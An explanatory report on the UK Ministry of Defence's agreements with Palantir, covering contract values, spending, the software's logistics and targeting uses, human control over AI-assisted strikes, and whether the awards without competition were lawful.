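# The UK Ministry of Defence's agreements with Palantir, 2022–2025

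## What did the Ministry of Defence and Palantir agree, and how much money is involved?

Palantir Technologies is an American company that sells software for combining and analysing large amounts of data. Peter Thiel, an early backer of Donald Trump, co-founded it, and Alex Karp is its chief executive. According to Prospect magazine, Palantir has spent a decade lobbying for and winning UK government contracts, with clients that include the National Health Service (NHS), the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence (MOD). The MOD uses Palantir's software to combine data from separate systems and plan operations.

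The MOD signed its first enterprise agreement with Palantir in November 2022, after using the company's software in operations for some years, according to a written answer to Parliament by the defence minister Luke Pollard (Parallel Parliament, *Palantir*, 2026). An enterprise agreement is a single contract that lets any part of an organisation use a supplier's software for a fixed period, so units don't have to buy it separately. The MOD signed a second one, more than three times as large, in December 2025. It invited no competing bids for either. Between the two contracts, the MOD and Palantir also agreed a "strategic partnership", which is not a contract, although ministers and journalists have sometimes treated it as part of one.

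| | Date | Value | Term | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 agreement | Awarded 25 November 2022 | £75.2m, payable by the MOD | 1 December 2022 to 30 November 2025 | Contract |
| 2025 partnership | Signed 18 September 2025 | No price; Palantir pledges to invest up to £1.5bn in the UK, and the partners look for "opportunities" worth up to £750m | Five years for the £750m; none stated for the £1.5bn | Non-binding statement of intent |
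| Follow-on agreement | Signed 30 December 2025 | £240.6m, payable by the MOD | 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2029 | Contract |

### The 2022 agreement

The Ministry of Defence (2023) valued the first contract at £75,215,711.11 in the award notice it published in April 2023. The supplier is Palantir's British subsidiary, Palantir Technologies UK, Ltd. Spread over three years, that is about £25m a year.

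For £75.2m, the MOD obtained Palantir's "tool-set" to meet its demand "at all security classifications". In its December 2022 press release, Palantir promised access for "any part of UK Defence", from headquarters to the front line, but at "multiple" classifications rather than all. Empty City's *Land and Expand*, a blog essay by a former government procurement lawyer, quotes the release at length and notes that the MOD published the main terms of the contract without the schedules. Neither the notice nor the press release breaks the £75.2m down by user, licence or programme, which makes it hard to compare the first contract with the second.

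### The 2025 partnership

John Healey, then Defence Secretary, signed the partnership with Palantir on 18 September 2025. The government's press release, *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation* (2025), includes two large sums that are easy to confuse but appear to describe money flowing in opposite directions.

Palantir is to invest up to £1.5bn in the UK. Separately, the partnership is to "identify opportunities with UK Defence" that could be worth up to £750m over five years. The £750m appears to be money the MOD might pay Palantir for software and services, although the release does not specify who would pay whom. Karp said the partnership would see "up to £750m invested in the most advanced AI-enabled defence technology", which makes possible public spending sound like a second investment by the company.

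Palantir, which then had about 1,000 staff in the UK, also committed to hiring up to 200 more. Up to 150 more jobs would be created elsewhere in the British defence technology sector "to deliver Ministry of Defence programmes". Together these make up the 350 jobs reported in headlines. If the second group works on MOD programmes, the MOD may end up paying for some of those jobs through its own orders. London is to become the base of Palantir's European defence business. The company is also to mentor small British firms and help them sell in the United States, some of this free of charge.

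The partnership does not bind the MOD. In a written answer of 24 February 2026, Pollard called it a "nonbinding statement of intent" (Parallel Parliament, *Ministry of Defence*, 2026). Three days later, he added in another answer that it is not a contract and does not commit the department "to any programme or expenditure" (Parallel Parliament, *Ministry of Defence*, 2026). Both answers concern the MOD's obligations, and Pollard did not say what, if anything, obliges Palantir to keep its commitments. But a non-binding document seems unlikely to bind only one party, so Palantir would seem to have no obligation to deliver the £1.5bn, the jobs and the headquarters unless the later contract repeats them.

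In the Commons on 10 February 2026, the minister Pollard omitted the words "up to" when he listed a "£1.5 billion investment into the UK" among the "new commitments" the government had secured (Parallel Parliament, *Ministry of Defence*, 2026). Later in the debate he credited the investment to the extension of the contract. *Revealed* (2026), an investigation by Cadwalladr, Young and Colbert for the news site The Nerve, described a strategic partnership signed in September 2025 "for £240m", but that is the price of the December contract.

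The confusion is understandable, because the partnership and the contract have a common history. Pollard told the Commons that the MOD had negotiated the partnership "as part of the development of the new enterprise agreement". In a written answer on 27 February, he said that the department negotiated the contract after the partnership and through separate commercial processes. He also disclosed that Healey's briefing for the September meeting had mentioned the coming contract, though the two sides did not discuss it there. These accounts are consistent if officials had the second contract in mind from the start but began formal negotiations only in the autumn.

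Pollard gave no figure in February 2026 for how much of the £1.5bn Palantir had spent, either in the debate or in those written answers. Progress is also hard to measure because the press release sets no deadline or yearly milestones for the investment. Nor does it define what counts as investment, so salaries, office leases and the purchase of British companies could all qualify. Every number in it is a maximum, so Palantir could invest a small fraction of the £1.5bn and still be within the wording.

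### The follow-on agreement

The MOD signed the second contract on 30 December 2025, thirteen days after making it public. The Ministry of Defence's *UK5* (2025), published at 1.39pm on 17 December, is a transparency notice, the document a UK authority uses to announce and justify a planned award without competition. The award notice, the Ministry of Defence's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2025), followed fourteen minutes later and started a standstill period, a pause before signature in which other suppliers can object. The standstill lasted eight working days, over Christmas, and ended on the day of signing.

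The £240.6m contract pays for "continued licencing and support" of data analytics used in strategic, tactical and live operational decisions. The software must work with the Palantir systems of NATO and other allies. The notices give the same figure with and without VAT, so it is unclear whether the price includes the tax. Pollard said in a written answer (Parallel Parliament, *Palantir*, 2026) that the whole sum falls within the MOD's existing budgets for the next three financial years and needed no separate Treasury approval.

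Unlike the partnership, this agreement carries obligations that the MOD says it will check. The contract details notice, the Ministry of Defence's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026), lists performance indicators to be reported every three months. Palantir must keep the platform available, respond to faults within time limits based on how critical they are, and meet the deadlines of specific military programmes. Another indicator covers "social value", the wider public benefit that British authorities ask of their suppliers. According to the full procurement record, published by the Cabinet Office (2026), this requires Palantir to "create and retain high quality jobs", offer training, bring start-ups and small firms into its supply chain, remove barriers for young people, manage the risk of modern slavery, deliver environmental benefits and look after the health of the contract's workforce.

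Some of this overlaps with what Palantir promised in September, but the published indicators contain no numbers and do not include the 350 jobs, the £1.5bn or the European headquarters. The contract may be more specific, but outsiders have not been able to check. *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* (Amin, 2026), an article in the investigative newsletter Democracy for Sale, reported on 12 November 2026 that the MOD had still not released the text, more than six months after the legal deadline. An official blamed an "admin error", and the department promised a redacted copy "imminently".

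#### The four months between the contracts

The first agreement ended on 30 November 2025 and the second began on 1 April 2026. The MOD kept using the software in between. On 10 February 2026, Pollard told MPs that it used Palantir's tools "on a daily basis". It is unclear on what terms it did so. The notice for the 2022 agreement shows no extension. Tussell's *Palantir Technologies UK Ltd / UK MoD Enterprise Agreement*, an entry in a commercial database of public contracts, lists the contract as non-renewable. The procurement record for the follow-on agreement covers only the period from April.

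The MOD may have extended the old contract without publishing a notice, bought a short bridging licence, or held licences that outlasted the agreement. Any of these would explain the continued use, and there is no direct evidence for one over another. The April start date is easier to explain, since the government's financial year begins on 1 April and the contract covers exactly three financial years.

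#### How large is the increase?

The follow-on agreement costs an average of £80.2m a year, 3.2 times the £25.1m a year for its predecessor, which had a term of the same length. Empty City points out that the contract notices give no reason for the rise. When the Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley accused Palantir in the Commons of "hiking up the price", Pollard replied that the service met a clear military need, but did not address the price. The rise could reflect a higher charge for the same software, or use by many more people and programmes. The notices don't include the number of users or licences under each contract, which would be needed to distinguish between these explanations.

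The £240.6m follow-on agreement may or may not count towards the £750m of opportunities in the partnership. If it does, it makes up 32% of the total, and the MOD would have to place another £509m of orders by September 2030 to reach the maximum. The agreement is worth £80m a year, a little over half the average of £150m a year needed to reach £750m over five years.

Neither the press release nor the contract notices establish whether the contract counts towards the £750m. The contract falls within the five years, and Healey's briefing connected it to the partnership. But Pollard insisted that the department negotiated the two separately, and a contract for continued licensing is not obviously an opportunity that the partnership had yet to "identify". The £750m is also an estimate rather than a budget, so the 32% is best treated as an illustration of scale.

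### What the MOD has actually spent

A contract's value covers only what the MOD agreed to buy under that contract, and it differs greatly from the total the MOD paid Palantir.

In *Revealed*, a later investigation for The Nerve, Colbert (2026) used freedom of information disclosures, departmental spending records and contracts to put total MOD spending on Palantir at £196m from April 2021 to 2026. This total seems to exclude the follow-on agreement, because Colbert counted about £372m of the government's commitments to Palantir as still unpaid. That sum equals the agreement's full £240.6m plus the £131.6m that remained on a £330m NHS contract after its first two years.

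Over roughly five years, the MOD paid Palantir £196m. The only enterprise agreement in force for most of that time was worth £75.2m, so even if the MOD paid that contract in full, it paid Palantir about £121m outside it.

Smaller contracts account for part of the money. In January 2026, Cadwalladr and colleagues counted MOD deals worth £388m across at least a dozen contracts and extensions. About £72m of that was outside the two enterprise agreements. That autumn, Amin reported that the Financial Times had found a further £186m of MOD spending on Palantir over the past decade that the ministry's published contracts do not account for.

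The £196m and the £186m should not be added together. The first is all spending over about five years, and the second is only the unexplained part of spending over ten, so they must overlap. How far they agree depends on what the MOD spent before April 2021, which can be estimated roughly:

- Suppose the 2022 agreement was the only published contract that the Financial Times set against the MOD's payments. Total spending over the decade would then be £75m plus £186m, or £261m. The Nerve's £196m accounts for most of this and leaves £65m for the years before April 2021, about £13m a year.
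- Suppose instead that the newspaper also allowed for the £72m of smaller deals. The total rises to £333m and the earlier years to £137m, about £27m a year.

Both results are possible. The second would mean that, before it had an enterprise agreement, the MOD was paying Palantir slightly more each year than the annual value of the agreement it later signed. That would be surprising, though not absurd given how much the department later spent outside that agreement. The two investigations are therefore compatible, but only within a range of about £70m. A firmer answer would require a record of each year's payments and the contracts they were made under. The estimate also assumes that the MOD paid the published contracts in full.

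At least some of the MOD's spending with Palantir is missing from the public notice websites. When asked in July 2025 what contracts the department had with the company, the minister Maria Eagle replied that details of central government contracts above £12,000 were on those websites, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2025). But Cadwalladr and colleagues found £15m of "cloud support" contracts between Palantir and AWE, the agency that designs and makes the UK's nuclear warheads, that were not on Contracts Finder, the government's official contracts website. They appeared on a dashboard run by the Crown Commercial Service, a central purchasing agency. The MOD would neither confirm nor deny that the contracts existed. Secrecy may explain why other contracts are missing too, but the £15m is a small part of the £186m.

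The annual cost of the follow-on enterprise agreement is more than three times that of the first. But the MOD was also buying from Palantir outside the first agreement, and its total spending averaged a little under £40m a year from 2021. That total has about doubled, provided that the follow-on agreement replaces all the smaller arrangements. If the MOD keeps buying from Palantir outside the agreement as it did before, it will pay more than £80m a year.

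## What do the armed forces use Palantir's software for, and what part does it play in targeting?

Palantir sells the MOD a general-purpose data platform. What the software does depends on the data and applications each team adds, so an engineer can use it to schedule repairs and an intelligence officer to follow an enemy unit. There is far more public evidence about its use in repairs and logistics than in targeting.

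### How the software works

Armed forces keep their records in many systems that nobody designed to work together. One database may hold a vehicle's repair history, another its location and a third the stock of spare parts. Palantir's software joins such records in stages, which Palantir (2023) described when it announced the first enterprise agreement:

1. The software takes in data from the separate sources.
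2. It cleans and harmonises them, for example by recognising that two databases list the same vehicle under different names.
3. It maps the result to an "ontology", a data model that shows records as objects, their properties and the relationships between them. Users see a vehicle and everything linked to it, instead of rows and columns.
4. Users search this model, build their own applications on it with little or no programming, and test how different plans would turn out.

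Eckstein (2023), in *Babcock, Palantir bank on data crunching to boost UK force readiness*, described a demonstration of this on army trucks. Babcock, a British company that builds and maintains military ships and vehicles, gave the demonstration at a London arms fair using Palantir's Foundry platform. The system combined data that Babcock already collected with readings from new engine sensors. It displayed how ready each truck was, identified the parts whose failure most often kept trucks off the road, and projected breakdowns. Tom Newman, a Babcock executive, said a commander could use it to choose the most reliable vehicles for an exercise.

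Suppose a unit has 30 trucks and needs 20. In the ontology, each truck is an object with properties such as its mileage and last service date, and is linked to its unit, its parts and the depot that stores them. This lets a planner ask for the 20 trucks least likely to break down and see that six of them will soon need the same pump, of which the depot has only two. She can then compare how many trucks would be ready on the day if she swapped some of them or ordered more pumps.

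All of this depends on accurate records. Newman said the "big up-front work" was to identify the data sources and make sure the data were correct and secure. If a service date is wrong, the software will rank that truck wrongly, and the planner may see no sign of the error on the screen.

### Uses in the Navy, the nuclear programme and the Army

Pollard (2026) said in February, when asked which projects involve Palantir, that individual delivery teams decide where to use the software and that the MOD does not routinely publish a list. Most of the detail about how it is used therefore comes from Palantir and its customers.

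The Royal Navy's use of the software is the best documented. In a 2021 press release, *Palantir Technologies and the Royal Navy Extend Contracts*, Palantir said that early in the Covid-19 pandemic the Navy took less than 48 hours to set up a "Recognised People Picture" in Foundry, where personnel reported their own status and commanders could see how the virus was affecting the force. The company also listed other uses, including alerts about equipment faults and stock shortages, and better-informed maintenance. Computing's *Palantir sign £75 million deal with Britain's Defence Ministry*, a trade press report, also mentions planning and logistics.

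Navy Command bought a year of Palantir's services for £10m from 3 March 2022, according to an official notice (Contracts Finder, 2022). It used G-Cloud, a catalogue from which public bodies can order cloud services without running a full tender. The notice does not include the purpose of the purchase. The price is about 40% of what the whole MOD agreed to pay each year under the 2022 agreement, which suggests that the Navy was already a heavy user.

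Rear Admiral Jim Higham, a serving officer, said in Palantir's own announcement of the 2022 agreement that Foundry was "driving radically improved availability" of ships and submarines. He gave no before-and-after figures for availability.

There is less evidence about nuclear work. Besides the "cloud support" contracts with the warhead agency AWE, Cadwalladr and colleagues found that the MOD team responsible for submarine reactors had spent £250,000 on Palantir's cloud software. These purchases show that organisations that maintain the nuclear deterrent are Palantir customers, but they don't establish that its software has any part in controlling or launching the weapons. The software could be for more ordinary work, such as keeping engineering records or managing parts.

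The nearest documented example for the Army is Babcock's truck demonstration, a contractor's project rather than an MOD trial. Babcock has since extended its use of Palantir to warship building, as UK Defence Journal's *Palantir tech to boost warship building with Babcock* reports, but that deal is also between the two companies and outside the MOD's agreements. Defence Digital, the MOD's central technology organisation and then part of Strategic Command, led the 2022 agreement for the whole department. Its public comments were about using data better in general.

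Official records and journalists have established that the armed forces buy the software. The benefits rest on statements by Palantir, Babcock and one admiral.

### Where the software enters the kill chain

A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. British forces follow a six-phase NATO version, according to a 2026 briefing by Parliament's science and technology office, POST. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an explainer by a group that records civilian casualties, uses six simplified stages, which make it easier to see where AI comes in:

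1. Sensors such as satellites, drones and radars collect data, in quantities too large for human analysts to process at the speed commanders want.
2. During surveillance, algorithms scan the images for changes. In the fictional attack that Airwars narrates, they flag twelve sites of unusual activity in a month.
3. Analysts identify what is there. Data fusion, the combining of information from several sources about the same thing, belongs here. It is the stage closest to the ontology: a suspected tank becomes an object to which analysts can attach a radar trace and a drone photograph.
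4. Commanders select targets. Software can rank the candidates and propose a weapon for each.
5. Forces carry out the strike.
6. Analysts assess the damage, and their findings become new data.

The government's account of the 2025 partnership puts Palantir mainly in the third and fourth stages. In *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*, it said that planners would fuse open-source and military data to give commanders "faster options for attacking an enemy target", and that the technology would "rapidly produce a plan" of attack. Palantir's marketing is similar. According to Computing, the company says its software can gather intelligence from satellites and social media and flag a moving enemy vessel.

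The government was describing capabilities that the partners would develop, so its account does not establish that British forces were already choosing targets this way. British forces do already rely on Palantir in operations. When the Ministry of Defence justified the follow-on agreement, it warned that changing supplier would disrupt military operations already under way. But operations include moving supplies and assigning aircraft as well as attacking targets, and the MOD has not publicly identified a British strike that involved Palantir's software.

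### The Digital Targeting Web and ASGARD

The government says that Palantir's kill-chain work will be "an element" of the Digital Targeting Web, the MOD's planned network linking sensors, commanders and weapons. POST describes the web as a series of connected systems rather than a single product. In its hypothetical example, a ground radar detects a suspected enemy tank. The network alerts a commander to a nearby reconnaissance drone, the drone confirms the tank's position, and the system matches the target to the best weapon within reach, which might be artillery, an armed drone or another tank.

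AI would do much of the sorting of targets. General Sir Richard Barrons, who co-wrote the 2025 Strategic Defence Review, told MPs in July 2026 that the digital targeting web would help with "ranking targets and allocating them to weapons systems". The campaign group Drone Wars UK quotes his evidence in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026).

The MOD has promised a basic working version in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. The review set aside £1bn, and the government added £1.8bn on 30 June 2026, according to Rozouvan's *UK DIP 2026*, written for the defence publisher Janes. In November the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, found strong foundations but gaps in putting the plan into practice. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* (2026) recommends that the MOD publish the reference architecture and standards that suppliers should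 build to. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell how large Palantir's "element" is or how easily another company's product could replace it.

ASGARD is the Army's contribution to the web. A prototype connected 850 soldiers by smartphone during a NATO exercise in Estonia in May 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *UK's Project ASGARD plots next steps following live trials in Estonia* (2025). In May 2026 the Army used the system in a headquarters at a London Underground station, from which it directed units in Estonia, according to InternetUA's *Танк проти коня* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Business Insider article.

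#### Does Palantir supply ASGARD?

ASGARD is an Army project, while the Digital Targeting Web covers all the services, so a company can work on the web without working on ASGARD. Some reports give the impression that Palantir works on ASGARD. Fitzmaurice (2025), in *UK announces GBP1.5bn partnership with Palantir*, wrote that the company's work would form part of "the UK's digital targeting web, or 'Asgard'". Two months earlier, the government had encouraged this confusion when its press release *Fundamental lethality shift for British Army spearheaded by novel targeting tech 'ASGARD'* (2025) called ASGARD "a pioneering digital targeting web".

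The evidence suggests that Palantir was not involved in the prototype. Breaking Defense lists about twenty participating companies, including IBM, Oracle and the German firm Helsing, but not Palantir. Other companies also filled the roles that would have suited Palantir. Calibre Defence's *Project Asgard* credits the American firm Anduril with the command-and-control network, Helsing with targeting software and Research Innovations with a digital system for coordinating air and ground fire. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril UK demonstrates edge data mesh capability for British Army* puts Anduril's software, Lattice, "at the heart" of the system.

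In January 2026 the MOD named 26 companies that can compete for further ASGARD work over four years. Computer Weekly quotes the department as calling this arrangement the "primary delivery route for Asgard", and names Oracle, BT and Deloitte among the suppliers. Drone Wars UK's *UK MoD awards 26 companies contracts to develop AI targeting system* (2026) names Anduril, Helsing, QinetiQ and Leonardo. It does not name Palantir as a supplier, although the group campaigns against the company and would have had good reason to mention it.

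Palantir therefore does not appear to have supplied the ASGARD prototype. It could still become a subcontractor, or its software could exchange data with ASGARD once the wider web is running.

### Ukraine and NATO

Ministers and Palantir both cite the war in Ukraine as proof that the technology works. The September 2025 press release describes it as "already being proven on the battlefield in Ukraine" and quotes Karp as saying that the war had "honed" it. Neither the government nor Karp explained which tasks the software performs in Ukraine or how well it performs them.

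According to POST, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation said its own DELTA network supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. This is the best-known Ukrainian figure, and it suggests that software linking sensors and weapons can operate on a large scale in a major war. However, DELTA is a different system from Palantir's, so the figure is not evidence about Palantir's product.

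Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* (2025) notes that NATO has bought Palantir's Maven Smart System. The United States uses Maven to combine satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals in one interface, and the system also generates targets and recommends weapons. NATO's purchase gives some support to the MOD's argument that its software must work with allied Palantir systems, but it doesn't show that British forces use Maven themselves. The MOD's transparency notice names no Palantir product, and the department might use other Palantir software to exchange data with Maven.

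### Who decides, and how much time they have

According to POST, the UK's policy is to keep "meaningful human control" over AI-enabled systems, with people responsible and accountable for their use. For weapons, the MOD requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in systems that identify, select and attack targets, and says it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon. Drone Wars UK calls the wording on human involvement "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The quoted wording sets no minimum time for a decision and does not specify what a commander must check.

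The Army's descriptions of ASGARD are similarly ambiguous. Defence sources told Breaking Defense that future versions could cue weapons autonomously, "upon final confirmation by commanders 'on-the-loop'". In most discussions of autonomous weapons, a person "in the loop" must approve each attack, while one "on the loop" supervises and can stop it. The sources' phrase combines the two, since it has commanders "on the loop" giving final confirmation. The policy may also be changing. Drone Wars UK cites a Financial Times headline from the summer of 2026, "UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval".

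Critics argue that requiring human approval may achieve little if recommendations arrive too quickly for anyone to question them. Drone Wars UK warns that soldiers could have minutes, or at worst seconds, to decide. It cites an American think tank's claim that Maven could allow small armies to make 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 officers shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Many tactical decisions are not strikes, so this figure only roughly indicates the time pressure on targeting.

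General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the Army, said in June 2026 that ASGARD had cut a corps headquarters' planning cycle from 72 hours to one and would let a corps hit ten times as many targets in a day, according to InternetUA. Staff could in principle use the time saved to check targets more carefully. But if the number of targets rises tenfold and the number of reviewers stays the same, each target gets a tenth of the attention, unless the software also relieves them of other work.

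An American strike on Iran shows how this can go wrong. On 28 February 2026, US missiles hit a primary school in Minab and killed at least 157 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of a neighbouring military site, but a wall had separated the two for at least nine years. Unnamed officials told Bloomberg News, in an investigation summarised by Drone Wars UK, that staff had reassessed more than a thousand potential targets in days, when earlier conflicts had allowed weeks or months. The officials said some staff had expected Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence, and some had relied on its AI too much.

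The Pentagon had not published its own findings more than six months later, so Maven's part in this strike remains uncertain. If Bloomberg's account is right, people did approve the targets, but their approval was not enough because an old record looked as reliable as a current one, as in the truck example.

Palantir says its software does not make lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Bloomberg also reported that the company has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies. The MOD similarly presents its Digital Targeting Web as support for human decision-makers. When a House of Lords committee urged the British government to "proceed with caution" on AI in weapons, the government replied that caution was already embedded throughout its approach, according to Computer Weekly.

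These replies settle who is responsible for a strike. Critics question whether that person has enough time and information to reject a recommendation, and the published policy guarantees neither. RUSI's Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026) favour faster targeting, but in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* they recommend balancing speed with legal and ethical safeguards.

### Has anyone tested it?

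There appears to be no published test of how accurate or fast Palantir's software is in British military use. The available figures all concern ASGARD's speed. They include Walker's claim about planning and a statement by DE&S, the MOD's equipment organisation, that decisions which took hours now take minutes. In November 2026 a ground robot made by ARX Robotics fed targets into ASGARD during an exercise in Kenya. The company says this made the process from detection to attack ten times faster (West, 2026, *ARX robot first to plug into British Army's ASGARD network*).

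The Army, its procurement arm and a manufacturer made these claims without giving an error rate for the targets. A system could be described as ten times faster even if it misidentified more targets.

The closest independent evidence on civilian harm concerns early US use of AI targeting in Somalia. *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation (Shabibi, 2026), found no evidence that the technology reduced harm, and civilian harm increased after it arrived. This doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, since the number and type of strikes may have changed at the same time. Early experiments in Somalia are also a poor guide to the software the MOD is buying now. RUSI recommends testing the British system in exercises at realistic scale that measure battlefield outcomes as well as whether the parts can share data.

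## Why were the contracts awarded without competition, and does the justification hold?

British public bodies must normally invite competing bids before they sign a large contract. The *Procurement Act 2023*, which governs the follow-on agreement, lists exceptions in Schedule 5, including prototypes, extreme urgency and cases where only one supplier can provide what the buyer needs. According to the government's *Guidance* on direct awards, a department that uses one of these exceptions must usually publish a transparency notice first. The older rules that applied in 2022 also made advertised competition the norm.

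The MOD has given specific public reasons only for the second award. These reasons rest largely on the ministry's dependence on software it was already using under the first.

### The 2022 award

The MOD awarded the first agreement through a "negotiated procedure without prior publication", in which a buyer deals with a chosen supplier without advertising the contract. Its award notice says only that the contract was not advertised "because for example only one supplier is capable of delivering the ...", or because of extreme urgency. The words "for example" suggest that this is standard text rather than the MOD's own reasoning. The MOD presumably relied on there being only one capable supplier, since urgency is unlikely to explain the lack of advertising for a three-year licence for software it already used.

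Other companies had little chance to object. Palantir announced the deal on 21 December 2022, three weeks after the contract began, and the award notice followed on 13 April 2023. Trade publications such as The Stack and ITPro (*MoD targets ‘integrated’ data-driven armed forces with £75m Palantir deal*) reported the price and the plans for using data at the time. Detailed criticism of the procedure seems to have come only in early 2026, when David Allen Green, the former government lawyer who writes Empty City, examined the 2022 documents.

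Green assumed that the Public Contracts Regulations 2015 applied, though he noted that defence also had special rules. Under the 2015 regulations, a buyer could skip competition for technical reasons or because of exclusive rights only if no reasonable alternative existed. The buyer also could not create the lack of competition by setting artificially narrow requirements.

The Defence and Security Public Contracts Regulations 2011 probably applied, rather than the main part of the Public Contracts Regulations 2015. Contracts that fall under the 2011 regulations are exempt from that part, according to Procurement Pathway's *Reg. 15 (PCR 2015)*, a civil service guide. The MOD bought the software for use "at all security classifications". The redacted contract, published as the Ministry of Defence's *Palantir Technologies UK Ltd / UK MoD Enterprise Agreement (EA) 2022-2025*, has a section on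 "List X", the scheme for companies that hold classified material on their premises. The award notice does not identify the regulations the MOD used, so this is an inference.

If the defence rules did apply, the conditions Green quoted may have been worded differently. But *The Defence and Security Public Contracts Regulations 2011* required the MOD to state in the contract award notice why it had not advertised the contract. The stock sentence hardly does that, so the MOD would not have met the requirement unless it published fuller reasons in another notice.

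### The legal case for the follow-on agreement

The Ministry of Defence relied on paragraphs 6 and 7 of Schedule 5 in its transparency notice of December 2025. Pollard repeated both grounds in a written answer on 17 February 2026 and said that the Defence Secretary had decided to award the contract (Parallel Parliament).

| Legal condition | The MOD's reason | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 6: for technical reasons, only one supplier can provide what is required | Only Palantir can license the data architecture, and only Palantir knows it well enough to support it fully | Whether the MOD needed this architecture or a capability that others could supply |
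| Paragraph 6: there are no reasonable alternatives | No separate reason given | Whether the MOD examined any alternatives |
| Paragraph 7: the existing supplier is extending or partly replacing what it already supplies | The contract is for "continued licencing and support" | Whether renewing the whole arrangement at 3.2 times the price counts as an extension |
| Paragraph 7: a new supplier's product would be different or incompatible, causing disproportionate technical difficulties | The MOD would have to rebuild the architecture, have it reaccredited for security and retrain staff, which would disrupt operations | How long this would take and what it would cost |

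#### Is Palantir the only possible supplier?

The MOD's first reason is almost true by definition, because no other company can license Palantir's own software. But the government's *Guidance* says that a buyer must still consider reasonable alternatives when a supplier has exclusive rights, and gives the example of choosing a different communication system. Without this requirement, any company that owned its software could keep a customer indefinitely without facing a competitor.

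Whether the justification holds depends on how the MOD defined its requirement. If it had asked for software that combines logistics records and lets planners compare options, several companies might have bid. Instead, it asked for continued support of a system already built on Palantir's architecture, which only Palantir could offer. The 2015 regulations explicitly barred buyers from artificially narrowing their requirements. Paragraph 6 of the 2023 Act does not repeat that wording, so the main safeguard is the condition that there be no reasonable alternatives. Green points out that the MOD has published no specification against which anyone could compare other products.

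The MOD has a stronger case when it cites compatibility with NATO and allied systems. Under the guidance, a need for equipment to work together can be a valid technical reason, particularly when the armed forces use it in operations, and so can an incompatibility that would force a complex redesign and delay an important service. But the allies' use of Palantir does not by itself prove that Britain must use it. Another company's product might be able to exchange data with allied systems, and the MOD has not publicly explained why it could not.

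There may also have been willing competitors. The Conservative peer Baroness Goldie told the House of Lords that British firms had been interested in bidding, according to UK Defence Journal. Their interest doesn't prove they could have done the work, but the MOD could have asked them. The guidance allows departments to consult the market or hold a limited informal competition before making a direct award. The MOD mentioned neither in its transparency notice.

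#### Would changing supplier be too difficult?

Paragraph 7 fits the MOD's case better, because it concerns the difficulty of changing supplier rather than the absence of competitors. A new supplier would almost certainly have to rebuild applications and obtain security approval for them, and users would need training. It is harder to judge whether these difficulties are "disproportionate", and the MOD has published no estimate of the time or money involved.

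Without such an estimate, outsiders can't tell whether staying with Palantir saved money. Suppose a competitor charged a third less than Palantir's £240.6m, saving the MOD about £80m on the contract. The MOD would come out £20m ahead if changing supplier cost £60m, but would lose £70m if the change cost £150m. Cost isn't the only consideration, since a cheaper system that failed during an operation wouldn't be worth the saving, but the MOD itself cited "significant cost" as a reason for not changing.

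It is also debatable whether the contract is an "extension". The guidance's examples for paragraph 7 are new radios that must work with existing ones and replacement engines for dockyard cranes. In both, the buyer adds to or replaces part of a system it already has, whereas the follow-on agreement renews the licences for the whole platform. The wording may still be broad enough to include this. The four-month gap between the contracts does not matter here, because under the guidance an "existing supplier" can be one whose contract has ended.

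If the main concern was disruption to military operations, the Act has a more direct exception. Paragraph 20 allows a direct award of certain defence contracts when this is necessary to maintain the armed forces' operational capability, readiness or safety. It applies even if there are reasonable alternatives, although the MOD needs Cabinet Office approval above a certain value. The MOD did not rely on this exception, but its availability makes it harder to argue that the law left the MOD no way to renew without a competition.

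No court appears to have ruled on the award. Based on the published evidence, the paragraph 7 justification is plausible, but the paragraph 6 justification lacks the assessment of alternatives it needs.

#### How much time did competitors have to object?

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) had pointed out that the rules set no minimum time between a transparency notice and the signing of a contract. A department could therefore sign soon after publishing the notice, which reduces its practical value. The standstill period gives competitors some protection, because the *Procurement Act 2023* forbids a department to enter into a contract before the period ends. The MOD set the period at the legal minimum of eight working days and signed on the last of them. The signing may therefore have been a few hours early, unless the contract took legal effect later.

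According to the guidance, a supplier has 30 days to bring a claim from when it knew, or should have known, of the grounds for one. The MOD published its reasons on the day it recorded the award decision, as the guidance recommends, and signed the contract 13 days later. But the guidance also allows a department to publish a transparency notice while it is still negotiating, and Healey's briefing had mentioned the coming contract in September. An earlier notice, perhaps in the autumn, would have given competitors more time to show that they could offer an alternative.

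### Why does the January notice give a different ground?

On 23 January 2026 the Ministry of Defence published its contract details notice, which confirms that it had signed the agreement. Under "direct award justification", the notice cites only paragraph 19 of Schedule 5, "qualifying defence contract new award rather than modification". For the detailed reasons, it refers readers to the earlier transparency notice, in which the MOD relied on paragraphs 6 and 7 instead.

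Paragraph 19 does not fit the facts well. It applies when a department could have amended an existing contract with the same supplier but signs a new one instead. The first enterprise agreement had expired a month before the MOD signed its successor, so the "existing contract" would have to be another one, or an extension the MOD has not disclosed. The amendment would also have to be insubstantial, or meet the Act's conditions for unforeseeable circumstances or additional purchases. A new three-year term at more than three times the price is hard to describe as insubstantial. According to the government's *Guidance*, this ground is in practice for contracts originally awarded by competition, and the 2022 agreement was awarded without it.

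The most likely explanation is that an official chose the wrong category on the form. Pollard cited only paragraphs 6 and 7 when he answered MPs three weeks later. The Cabinet Office's procurement record shows that the MOD edited the notice on the afternoon of the day it appeared but left the category unchanged.

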